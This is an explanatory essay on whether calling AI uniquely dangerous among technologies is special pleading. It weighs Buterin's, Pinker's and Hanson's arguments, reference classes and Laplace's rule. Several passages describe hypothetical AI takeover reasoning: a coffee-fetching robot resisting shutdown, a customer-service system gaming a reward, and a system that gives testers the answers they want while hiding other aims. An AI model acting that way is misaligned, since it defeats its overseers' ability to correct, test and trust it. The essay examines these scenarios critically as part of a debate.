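# Is treating AI as uniquely dangerous among technologies special pleading?

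## What exception do advocates make for AI, and when would it be special pleading?

Some people welcome nearly every other new technology but hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs exceptional caution. Their criteria for this exception are properties that, in their view, make AI more dangerous than aircraft or the printing press. Critics find the exception unjustified, whatever they think of AI's other harms. The psychologist Steven Pinker points to past false alarms about technology, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the criteria also fit our own descendants, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology.

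Much of this criticism rests on a charge of special pleading, which means exempting one case from a rule applied to others without showing a relevant difference between them. Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule and on the criteria for an exception, so it helps to begin with someone who states both.

### An optimist's exception

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) in response, Fortune (2023) reported, to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the way to build it. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are all visible, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh each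 of them. He thinks even a decade of delay does great harm. He also recalls that the pessimistic "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s ended up inspiring China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. He therefore starts out uneasy about any argument for slowing technology down.

Then comes a section with the heading "AI is fundamentally different from other tech, and it is worth being uniquely careful".

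Buterin argues that AI is not only a technology but also a new type of mind, one that is quickly gaining intelligence and has a serious chance of overtaking human mental faculties. He classes it with only a few events: humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing unicellular life, the origin of life, and "perhaps" the Industrial Revolution. People who dismiss worries about AI, he says, tend to see it as "just another technology", like social media, encryption, contraception, telephones, airplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel. He grants that all of these disrupted society and that many people opposed them, but that the pessimists were, on balance, wrong every time.

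Buterin changes the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds in a new one. Among technologies like the wheel and the telephone, the base rate of justified pessimism (how often it proved right) is, by his own account, close to zero. The class he moves AI into is too small and odd to yield a base rate, and he claims only that there is less precedent to go on. The boundary of that class is also unclear, because it includes the Industrial Revolution, which was a technological change and the source of much of the progress he praises.

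The second half of the argument concerns the size of the harm. Buterin writes that climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war could do terrible damage and still leave parts of civilisation able to rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds human intelligence) that turned against people "may well leave no survivors". He thinks it might turn against them because of instrumental convergence: acquiring resources and securing its own safety are useful steps towards a very wide range of final goals, the Earth contains resources, and humans are a predictable threat to such a system's safety. He calls this a speculative hypothesis and warns against stories with many steps, but adds that the arguments have survived over a decade of scrutiny. Surviving that scrutiny is modest support for a claim about systems that nobody had yet built.

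Buterin also has worries that do not depend on extinction. Humans might end up as the pets of machines that run everything. A dictator with automated surveillance and robot armies would no longer need the cooperation of officials and soldiers, who have sometimes refused it. This last worry is a weaker basis for an exception because AI would be extending an old trend. Buterin observes that modern transport had already loosened the limits that distance once set on central power.

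Although Buterin favours exceptional caution about AI, his essay recommends "d/acc", the deliberate acceleration of defensive and decentralising technologies, rather than a simple halt. In July 2026, the Russian state outlet RT en Español reported on a later post of his in *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026). According to the report, Buterin remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, feared proposals that would concentrate control in a few governments or large companies, and admitted that he did not know which camp would prove right.

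Other technology enthusiasts have made a similar exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former technology journalist, wrote that he came to his fear of AI reluctantly, having always been fascinated by technology. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared AI systems to strange creatures that people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair. The image conveys how different he thinks AI is, but a sceptic would still need criteria to identify which property makes it different.

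### The criteria

Seven properties recur in the case for an exception. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace several of them to particular authors, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the danger of AI goals that clash with human ones, and Irving John Good, writing in 1965, for the idea of a machine that improves its own intelligence. Bostrom's book also lists ease of duplication among the advantages of a digital mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. To illustrate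 the speed of a sudden jump to superintelligence, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likens it to a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week, compared with global warming's few degrees over a century.

| Criterion | Definition | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Own goals | The system acts on goals of its own, which may conflict with what people want | Bostrom; Russell |
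| Beyond human ability | The system surpasses people in intelligence across the board | Buterin |
| No second attempt | A failure could leave nobody able to learn from it and try again | Buterin |
| Trained, not designed | Developers shape the system by training and understand its workings poorly | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Copying | The system can multiply itself as software | Bostrom |
| Self-improvement | The system can make itself, or its successors, more capable | Good |
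| Pace | AI advances faster than institutions can adapt to it | Yampolskiy |

Several of these seven points support alarm only in combination. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants. Russell illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine with a badly specified goal will still have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. If it can also improve its own intelligence, it may quickly surpass its makers. When they notice the error and try to switch it off or change its goal, it will have a reason to resist and the ability to do so successfully.

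So "no second attempt" is mostly a conclusion from the earlier steps of the argument, not a further observation about AI, and doubts about those steps apply to it too. Someone who thinks AI systems will have no goals of their own has little reason to accept that this particular failure would be final.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this route to catastrophe from another, through accidents and misuse. They mention a drug-discovery system that researchers could easily repurpose to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Misuse is a serious danger, but by itself it is a weak reason for an exception, since people also misuse chemistry and guns. An advocate who relied on it would have to show that AI increases the danger far more than chemistry or guns do.

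### When an exception is justified

The philosopher Bradley Dowden, quoted in the reference article *Special pleading*, defines the fallacy as applying a general principle to various situations but not to a special one that interests the arguer, even though the principle properly applies there too. Everyone makes exceptions, and making one is special pleading only when the principle still applies to the excepted case.

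*Fallacies of Evading the Facts*, a chapter in a critical thinking textbook, treats special pleading as a double standard. It gives the example of a man who admits he is neither a doctor nor a pharmacist, but says he knows his body and can take a medicine without a prescription. He says everyone else needs to consult a doctor. Other people know their own bodies too, so he has given no reason to exempt only himself.

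Surgeons are an exception to the general rule against cutting people with knives. The rule exists to protect people from injuries they have not agreed to, and a surgeon has the patient's consent, the training to limit the damage and the purpose of healing. These differences justify the exception because they bear on the reason for the rule. Steady hands and a degree would not be enough. *Informal Fallacies*, another textbook chapter, uses the surgeon to illustrate the opposite of special pleading, the fallacy of accident, which is applying a general rule to a case whose circumstances make it inapplicable. Critics accuse advocates of the AI exception of special pleading, but if AI does differ in a way that bears on the reason for the rule, the critics are committing the fallacy of accident.

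Buterin's own essay includes a technological example, the Montreal Protocol, which he credits with the recovery of the ozone layer. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A person could support the treaty and still favour refrigerators, industrial chemistry and progress. The relevant difference was physical, since these gases are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chemists could study that process regardless of their views on the products. Supporters applied the same principle to halons, which were useful in fire extinguishers, and the treaty restricted those as well.

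Whether AI differs from other technologies in a relevant way depends on why one presumes in favour of technology to begin with. Buterin does so partly because one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided that people make the effort. Smog and acid rain fit this pattern, but a disaster that left no survivors would not, because there would be no next version. Critics dispute that AI could cause such a disaster, but if it could, that would be a relevant difference under Buterin's own rule.

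### Four conditions and three objections

Logically Fallacious' *How to Spot the Special Pleading Fallacy in Arguments* gives a checklist: whether someone is applying a general rule, whether they make an exception to it, whether a relevant difference supports the exception, whether the same reasoning would work in similar cases, and whether the exception is based on principle or convenience. Adapted to technology, the checklist yields four conditions that a sound criterion must meet.

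One requirement is that the criterion exclude the technologies the advocate accepts. "People can use it to do harm" fails because it also covers kitchen knives.

The criterion must also include AI, and whether it does may depend on whether "AI" means the products now in use or a superintelligence that some researchers predict. An advocate can legitimately argue about the predicted kind, but then needs evidence for the prediction, and the existence of today's systems is not a substitute for that evidence.

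A property is relevant only if it makes harm more likely or more severe. Having learned from text distinguishes an AI system from an aeroplane, but does not by itself make it more dangerous. Among the criteria in the table, goals of its own would make a harmful act more likely, a pace that institutions cannot match would make timely correction less likely, and the lack of a second attempt would make the loss larger.

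Finally, independence means that the criterion has support apart from the verdict on AI. Someone undecided about AI should be able to see why the property matters and check whether a given technology has it. "Dangerous in the way that only superintelligence is dangerous" meets the other three conditions, if one grants the danger, but fails this one because it gives an undecided reader no reason to think the property matters and no way to check for it.

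Making one condition easier to meet can make another harder. Most of the criteria, taken singly, fit something that people already live with. Yeast copies itself, chess programs outplay every human, and physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works. An advocate can reply that only AI combines these properties. This helps with exclusion but makes inclusion harder to meet, because AI must now have every property on the list. The longer and more tailored the list, the more it also looks as though someone wrote it to reach a chosen answer.

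Each of the main objections to the exception denies one of the conditions. Critics who find a criterion too broad deny the exclusion condition, arguing that the property also belongs to technologies or institutions that advocates accept. Advocates can then narrow the criterion, extend their caution to the other cases (as supporters of the Montreal Protocol did with halons), or drop it. Keeping the criterion while ignoring the other cases would be special pleading in the strict sense.

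Critics who raise the poor-fit objection say that AI, as companies build it and people use it, does not meet the criterion. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer can change as the systems change.

Critics who raise the after-the-fact objection argue that the criterion is not independent of the conclusion, because the advocate held the conclusion first and chose the criterion to support it. Such a history can justify suspicion, but it cannot settle whether the property is real or dangerous. One remedy is to set the tests early. RT en Español reported that Buterin proposed agreeing in advance on indicators of serious risk from AI, such as a grave economic crisis or large-scale security threats. These indicators would answer only part of the objection, because they would show whether harm was arriving but not whether it was of a kind peculiar to AI.

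None of the objections in this group is mainly about relevance, but the too-broad objection can indirectly cast doubt on it. If many things that have done little damage share a property, that property may not be very dangerous.

Critics who call AI "just another technology" need to defend that claim as much as advocates need to defend calling it "fundamentally different". Comparing AI to the printing press is an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists faulty analogy among the core fallacies. An analogy is faulty when the similarities are too remote to support the conclusion. The entry's example is the inference that a nation will want to use new weapons because a child wants to play with a new toy.

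### What a successful charge would establish

If an advocate's criterion fails one or more of the conditions, he is guilty of special pleading, but that doesn't show that AI is as safe as the technologies he accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". The premises of such an argument support its conclusion badly, but the conclusion can still be true. The man who skips the doctor argues badly when he says that he knows his body, but the medicine may still do him no harm.

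The same caution applies to arguments about motives. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, opponents reject Thompson's wetlands proposal because she was arrested for hunting without a licence, but her plan may still be excellent. Likewise, an advocate may be right about AI even if he picked his criteria late or his employer gains from a reputation for prudence. Researchers who are sceptical of AI risk may also be right. Yampolskiy attributes some of their scepticism to salaries, stock options and threatened self-esteem, but these motives, while they may explain the view, are not evidence against it.

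In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies, Dowden explains that good and bad slippery-slope arguments share the same form, and that their quality depends on how probable each step is. Claims of exception are similar. The surgeon and the self-medicating man both argue that "this case is different", and we can distinguish their defences only by looking at the facts about surgery and medicine.

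A successful charge of special pleading removes one support for the exception. The advocate then falls back on his general rule, which for most technology enthusiasts still allows a good deal of caution. For example, aircraft makers must prove their designs safe before anyone flies in them. He may also have other criteria that survive the charge. The charge doesn't apply to someone who never accepted the rule, such as a person who wants strict precaution for every powerful technology. That person may be wrong about technology in general, but isn't asking for an exception for AI.

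## Do past false alarms about technology count against this one?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker documents long-run gains in health, wealth and safety, and devotes one chapter to existential threats, which could end civilisation or the human species. In *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from that chapter for Popular Science, he calls climate change and nuclear war serious, unsolved but solvable problems, and an AI that enslaves or kills everyone a much more dubious prospect. He had already written in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that this fear was closer to the year-2000 computer bug than to the Manhattan Project. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he listed the threats that do worry him as climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism.

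Pinker has four main arguments, and only one of them, that earlier prophecies of technological doom failed, comes from history. The others concern AI itself. He holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers make machines safe as they build them, and that a machine clever enough to take over would understand what people had asked of it. He has repeated these arguments with little change in a 2020 debate with Stuart Russell published by the Future of Life Institute, a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and a June 2024 podcast interview. The articles he lists under *News* on his website from December 2025 to September 2026 have titles about universities, common knowledge and human progress, not AI.

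### The year-2000 bug and other failed prophecies

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In the 1990s computer scientists began to warn that old programs would read 2000 as 1900 and crash. Respectable people predicted that elevators would stop, incubators would fail, aircraft would fall and missiles would launch. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on reprogramming, and then almost nothing happened. In an essay for The Globe and Mail, adapted from the same chapter, Pinker recalls being in New Zealand at midnight and phoning his family to tell them so.

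Pinker is probably right that the Y2K bug was a false alarm, and Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, also counts it as one, though he disagrees with Pinker about AI. Someone could object that nothing went wrong because 100 billion dollars was spent on preventing it. Pinker compares the reprogrammers to a salesman of elephant repellent who takes credit for the absence of elephants. His better argument is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. This is only a rough natural experiment, because the unprepared often ran software that its makers had corrected for other customers, and some of them depended less on old mainframes. Still, if the danger had been close to what was predicted, some of the unprepared should have suffered badly.

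The comparison with AI is weaker. One participant in a conversation published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk points out that the year-2000 worries concerned faults in code that people had written and could fix, whereas the way developers build AI makes it much harder to understand. Programmers in 1999 knew exactly what the fault was, even if they overestimated its effects.

Pinker's wider list of failed prophecies is an odd mixture. It includes cars with nuclear engines, cities under the sea, Martian colonies, made-to-order babies and zombies stored in warehouses as a supply of spare organs. Most of these are technologies that did not arrive, so they count against confident predictions that advanced AI is imminent. They tell us little about what it would do if it came. Pinker himself observed in 2015 that experts have also laughed at advances that soon happened, and he later supplied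 an example. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's later chatbot, had made up the precedents. (The episode vindicates his low opinion of the output more than his forecast of its use.)

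Counting only the false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because that requires counting the true ones as well. Pinker's essay mentions two, the ozone hole and atmospheric nuclear testing, as global challenges that the world has dealt with. He uses the year-2000 panic to support the more modest claim that even technically competent people are prone to apocalyptic delusions, and it does support that. He says outright that it does not show every warning to be a false alarm.

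Aaronson replied with a different precedent, the early spread of COVID. In February 2020, he recalled, serious intellectuals seemed expected to explain what was wrong with extrapolating it, because the conclusion looked absurd. He granted that outsiders often do better to doubt such extrapolations, but stressed that this one looked right only a month later. Pinker found the analogy unhelpful because epidemiologists can count infections, while he thinks intelligence is not a single quantity that could grow exponentially.

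### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate?

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, a competition for mates and scarce resources, so human reasoning comes with a desire to defeat rivals. A designed system need not have that desire. Fearing that it will, he writes, is like fearing that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), he offered women as proof that high intelligence can exist without an urge to conquer.

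Most advocates of caution accept the premise, which Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But they argue that a system can seek power without having an urge for it. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the argument that Buterin also relies on. Swoboda and colleagues trace it to Bostrom and, before him, to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, writing in 2008. Russell's usual illustration is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so a robot that compares the likely results of its actions has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it feels no fear or pride.

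In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker argued that complex systems don't always work for their own survival. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings to defend the colony. Two years later, commenters in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* wrongly concluded from his remarks about alpha males that he had never encountered the argument that every complex system must try to survive.

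Omohundro's argument is only about systems that choose actions by predicting their results, so the iPhone is a poor counterexample. The bee is consistent with the argument. It gives up its life for what Pinker describes as its programmed goal, the survival of the colony, and a system that valued its own existence only as a means would do the same whenever dying served its goal better. But the bee does suggest that a designer might build a system whose goals include accepting shutdown, or one that, like most people, wants limited amounts of most things, so that more resources soon cease to matter. Pinker says that a designed system "wants what we tell it to want". If developers can reliably make that true, he has an answer to the coffee robot. Advocates doubt that they can, because developers train the system and do not write its wants down.

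In 2018 Pinker noted that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. That was true of programs that captioned photographs or played Atari games, but they could hardly have done so. Systems that are capable of it have to be checked separately.

### How much could more intelligence achieve?

Pinker's doubt that superintelligence is possible underlies these arguments. He thinks intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each suited to certain problems, and that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single ability that works on every problem.

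Aaronson imagined a computer simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than normal. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would find special relativity in a few hours. If sped-up simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen joined it, and all three could work with copies of themselves, ordinary humans would soon have little to do but carry out their ideas. Pinker replied that a thousandfold gain in speed is negligible in a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity, and that laboratories and particle accelerators would still produce data only as fast as physical processes allow. He added that Einstein's remedy for war was a world government, and that thinking of it in seconds would not have made it a wiser idea.

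Aaronson has the stronger argument about the search, because the simulation would have Einstein's own knack for skipping unpromising theories and would also work faster. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist quoted in the adapted chapter in Popular Science, applies it to self-improvement. An AI that designs a faster chip must still get someone to build a fabrication plant, which takes a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world. That would slow runaway improvement, perhaps by years, but it would not rule out a system that became much more able than people at a slower pace.

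The exchange continued the next month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which we would recognise if we saw them but will never see. Aaronson took this as a concession that the idea makes sense, and asked why human brains should be anywhere near the physical limit of intelligence, when the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply had constrained them. He argued that we can call aeroplanes and smartphones mere tools only because there are still so many tasks that we can do and they can't.

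### Do engineers build in safety as they go?

Pinker thought it bizarre to think that roboticists would forget safeguards, when common sense had been enough for food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars. The 2018 chapter makes the same argument, that developers build AI in increments, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He likes to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers simply talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down.

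The history of Pinker's examples is less reassuring than he makes it sound. Carmakers sold cars for more than half a century before American law required seat belts in new ones. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split, and so traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Later airliners were safer because engineers knew why the Comets had failed. Common sense helped in each case, but much of the knowledge came from accidents, and people survived to use it. Pinker's argument would hold for AI as well if the first grave failure of an AI system were also survivable, but whether it would be is in dispute.

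Pinker's argument also depends on a forecast that AI will progress slowly. In 2015 he wrote that the worry about runaway machines assumes AI will arrive faster than engineers can design precautions, whereas real progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and would leave time to learn from each version. In 2022 he admitted to Aaronson that the new language models had refuted his intuitions about what large networks could do.

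Pinker's advice in the chapter for dealing with an all-powerful, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer is not to build one, and in 2024 he summed up AI safety as keeping such systems away from the power grid. When he asked his interviewer, Michael Moynihan, who would be moronic enough to empower a system like that, Moynihan said he could think of a few people. Advocates could accept both pieces of advice, but they expect companies and governments, under pressure from rivals, to build the system and connect it, so they think the advice needs to be enforced.

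He assesses deliberate misuse by multiplying probabilities. An evil genius would need a thirst for mass murder, great technical skill, a loyal and competent team and the luck to escape detection, and each requirement makes the scenario less likely. That is correct for any one scenario, but the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that at least one of many scenarios comes true, and it can only rise as people think of more routes. AI might also remove some of the requirements, such as the need for a team.

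### Would a clever system misread its orders?

Pinker argues that stories about an AI pursuing a single goal too literally are self-refuting. In one, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a fixed level floods a town. In another, an AI told to end cancer exterminates the people who might get it. He says these stories require humans brilliant enough to build an omnipotent machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what a simple request means. He compares AI to cars, which are designed with brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter, and not only for speed. In his view, intelligence partly consists of balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker in context.

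This argument is persuasive against the idea of AI as a literal-minded genie, because a system able to outwit governments would know that the people who asked about the dam did not want a flood.

But if, as Pinker himself argues, being smart is not the same as wanting something, then understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it too. A good tax lawyer knows what the legislature intended and uses the loophole anyway. Suppose a company trains a system to answer customers and rewards it whenever a customer marks a problem as solved. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the mark, which may be solving problems or coaxing people into clicking. A more intelligent system could accurately describe what the company wants and still pursue the clicks. The ability to weigh several goals is part of intelligence, as Pinker says, but which goals a system weighs depends on its training.

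The argument now rests on his confidence that no one would hand over so much control without testing. Tests of a bridge are informative partly because a bridge behaves the same way whether or not inspectors are present. But an AI system that understood what its testers wanted, and cared about something else, would have a reason to give the answers they wanted.

### What a hundred harmless technologies would prove

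A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Alignment is one of six words of the year* says Pinker was right about human progress but accuses him of extrapolating the trend to AI. This is unfair to his arguments about motives and engineering, which don't depend on history having gone well. But many people do draw this inference from the record, and a simple calculation shows how strongly the record can support it.

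Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from past trials. If the event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, its estimated probability on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If humanity has developed 100 major technologies and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/102, or about 1%.

Let *p* be the chance that a major technology causes extinction, and assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of 100 technologies in a row without causing extinction is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is tiny unless *p* is small. On these assumptions, the average of *p*, with each value weighted by that chance, is 1/102, and there is a 95% probability that *p* is below about 3%.

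The estimate depends on how technologies are counted, and nobody knows how to count them. Someone who lists propeller aircraft, jets and helicopters separately could reach 1,000 technologies and an estimate of 0.1%. The starting assumption is also pessimistic, since it gives humanity only about an even chance (101/201) of surviving the next hundred technologies. Pinker would presumably reject the whole exercise, because he regards any stated probability for such a rare event as a measure of the assessor's confidence. That objection also applies to critics who call the risk minuscule.

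Taken at face value, a 1% chance of killing everyone means some 80 million expected deaths among the about eight billion people alive, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The record of harmless technologies therefore can't by itself show that the risk is negligible. But the rule assigns the same 1% to whatever technology comes next, however mundane, so it can't support an exception for AI either.

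Pinker objects to multiplying small probabilities by enormous harms. He told Russell that by that reasoning we should take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, because the chance is not quite zero and extinction is infinitely bad. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise. Pinker's objection is sound against anyone who relies on an infinitesimal probability, but most people who warn about AI think the probability is much higher because of what companies are trying to build.

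Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons led to the invasion of 2003. In his debate with Russell, he added that fear of nuclear power kept other countries from using it, as France did, to limit climate change. Russell drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the public lost the benefits of nuclear power because the industry paid too little attention to its risks and Chernobyl happened. The two accounts are compatible, since a real accident made people afraid and, by Pinker's reckoning, the fear then did more damage than the accident.

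A more basic problem with Laplace's calculation is that it assumes AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. Drawing 100 white balls from an urn gives evidence about the next ball from that urn, but not about a ball from a different one. People who think AI is like electricity will accept the estimate, while those who consider AI uniquely dangerous say it comes from a different urn. The clean record cannot settle this dispute without assuming the answer. However, those who claim AI is different have to show a relevant difference, or they could use the same claim to dismiss any record.

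### A different reference class

Every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ widely. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A new AI system is a technology, but if it were more capable than people, its arrival would also belong to the class of encounters between more and less capable species, where the outcomes are often worse. Pinker rejects this comparison, which he describes as AI being to humanity what humanity was to the passenger pigeon. Russell sees some merit in it. He told Pinker that chimpanzees beat humans at some short-term memory tasks, yet nobody asked to choose between the two species would hesitate.

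Suppose a biologist lists 20 such encounters and finds that the weaker species died out in five (the figures are invented). Applied to this list, Laplace's rule gives 6/22, or 27%, instead of 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the class chosen.

This list is no easier to draw up than the other. The dodo and the passenger pigeon come to mind because they are gone, but city pigeons, rats and crows have benefited greatly from people. Chickens outnumber any wild bird, though they live in conditions no one would choose. Pinker's own essay offers more reference classes. A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. He also says that most civilisations that ever existed have been destroyed, which would suggest a much higher risk.

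Pinker objects to comparing AI with species because natural selection shaped all species and will not have shaped AI. He uses this difference to take AI out of a class with a bad record, just as advocates use other differences to take it out of a class with a good one. Either side may argue for an exception. Pinker's difference bears on inherited aggression, so it weakens the comparison considerably, but it doesn't affect the coffee robot example, because that robot had no ancestors and no aggression. There is no formula for choosing the right class. The best one can do is group cases by features that affect the outcome, and identifying those features means going back to the arguments about goals, testing and pace.

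### Why survivors never find an extinction

Any surviving civilization will find zero extinctions in its own past, however dangerous its technologies were. Imagine 1,000 planets that each develop 100 technologies. If each technology carries a 1% risk of extinction, about 366 planets will survive. If the risk is 5%, only about six will, but their historians will also find a record of zero extinctions.

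Philosophers disagree about whether a clean record is evidence of safety. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, people who find themselves alive might reason that survival is far more likely if technologies are safe, which would leave most of Laplace's inference intact. Those who reject Leslie's reasoning say that anyone who examines a record must already have survived, so survival is not evidence for one level of risk over another and none of Laplace's inference holds.

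Nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone, but people do survive and record smaller ones. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some to have killed a tenth of humanity by accident, and none has. This is evidence that technologies in general rarely come that close. It is weaker evidence about a danger that smaller disasters would not precede, such as an AI system that concealed its aims until it could achieve them.

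The EA Forum's *Book review* of *Enlightenment Now* makes a related complaint, that one large enough disaster could undo centuries of progress. Pinker accepts a similar point about war. He told Moynihan that wars have become rarer and less deadly and that a future war could be worse than any before, and he called these two separate facts that are both true. Likewise, ordinary technological accidents can become rarer and less deadly even if a catastrophe with AI could be worse than any before.

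### What research on technology panics shows

Radio did not threaten extinction, so people could study the panic about it whether or not the fears were justified. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, compares the alarm over children's addiction to radio dramas in the 1940s with the present alarm over social media, and describes how such episodes repeat. A new medium spreads, and adults begin to fear for the young. Politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory carried over from the last medium, and before they have firm results another device arrives and sets off the next round of fear.

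Orben's account gives a reason to discount alarm as such. If a society becomes frightened of each new medium in much the same way, its fear is little evidence that the medium is harmful. The fear is also little evidence that the medium is safe, because people who panic at everything will sometimes panic at something harmful. Orben did not show that radio, television or games were harmless, and part of her complaint is that this kind of research comes too late to establish whether they were. Her cases are also all media, and the fears concerned children's minds and habits, so she offers no error rate for warnings about physical hazards such as asbestos or leaded petrol, let alone about extinction.

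Pinker was at first sceptical of one of these alarms, the claim by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge that social media was worsening young people's mental health. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that their case had grown stronger and that he now gave it more credence.

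## Do the criteria also fit our descendants, companies and markets?

Robin Hanson thinks the properties people fear in AI will belong to every generation after us, with or without machines. He argues that children have always ended up more capable than their elders, changed values their elders cherished and won most of the conflicts between them. He concludes that anyone who fears AI on those grounds should either fear the future in general or explain what makes machines worse.

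In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), Hanson assumes that human culture is very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years it has changed at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold very different values, perhaps while some of us are still alive and have to live among them as the weaker party. AI researchers call a system "unaligned" when its goals differ from those its makers intended, and Hanson points out that our descendants were never going to be aligned with us either.

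The last assumption is hard to grant without also assuming AI. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and growth fifty times faster would double it every six months. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, so such an economy would need workers that can be produced much faster. In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson expects very fast population growth from AIs and "ems", or computer emulations of human brains. His default future, which is supposed to exclude AI, therefore probably already includes machine minds. Without them, values would still drift, but more slowly, and fewer people would live long enough to come under the power of strangers.

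The later post applies the same reasoning to seven worries about AI, including falling wages, alienation and who should get credit for work done with a machine's help. Hanson sees each as a worry about the future, which AI merely makes arrive sooner. He argues that AIs will "literally be descended from us", change their priorities as descendants do and win their conflicts with us. To prevent this, he says, we would need powers over our descendants that no earlier generation has had.

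Hanson suspects that prejudice explains part of the special fear of AI. Most people who responded to him in 2023 said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, because humans would surely share more of their values, but he found they could explain little about why. In an earlier post on regulation, which Econlib quoted, he similarly complained that people hold machine control to a higher standard than human control, and firms to a higher standard than individuals, even when the consequences seem similar. Clever people can think up justifications, but he doubts that these are why most people support the difference.

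One reader answered that he and his friends welcome new technology in general and fear only AI. That view is justified only if AI differs in a relevant way. Hanson's 2023 post lists three differences between the future he expects by default and a takeover by one AI: the AI would come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, the change would be much faster, and a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson doubts that the AI's origin matters much and finds the speed implausible. He gives more weight to property because his remedy depends on it.

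### Law before shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson described asking his students what future robots they would like. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop he had just attended would accept impressive robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. He thought both groups had missed the point. Someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where he can prosper and where nobody will rob or kill him, rather than one whose people give the right answers to surveys about values. Once robots far surpass us, he argued, we will be like people choosing where to retire, with savings but few skills to sell, and we will mainly need neighbours who respect property.

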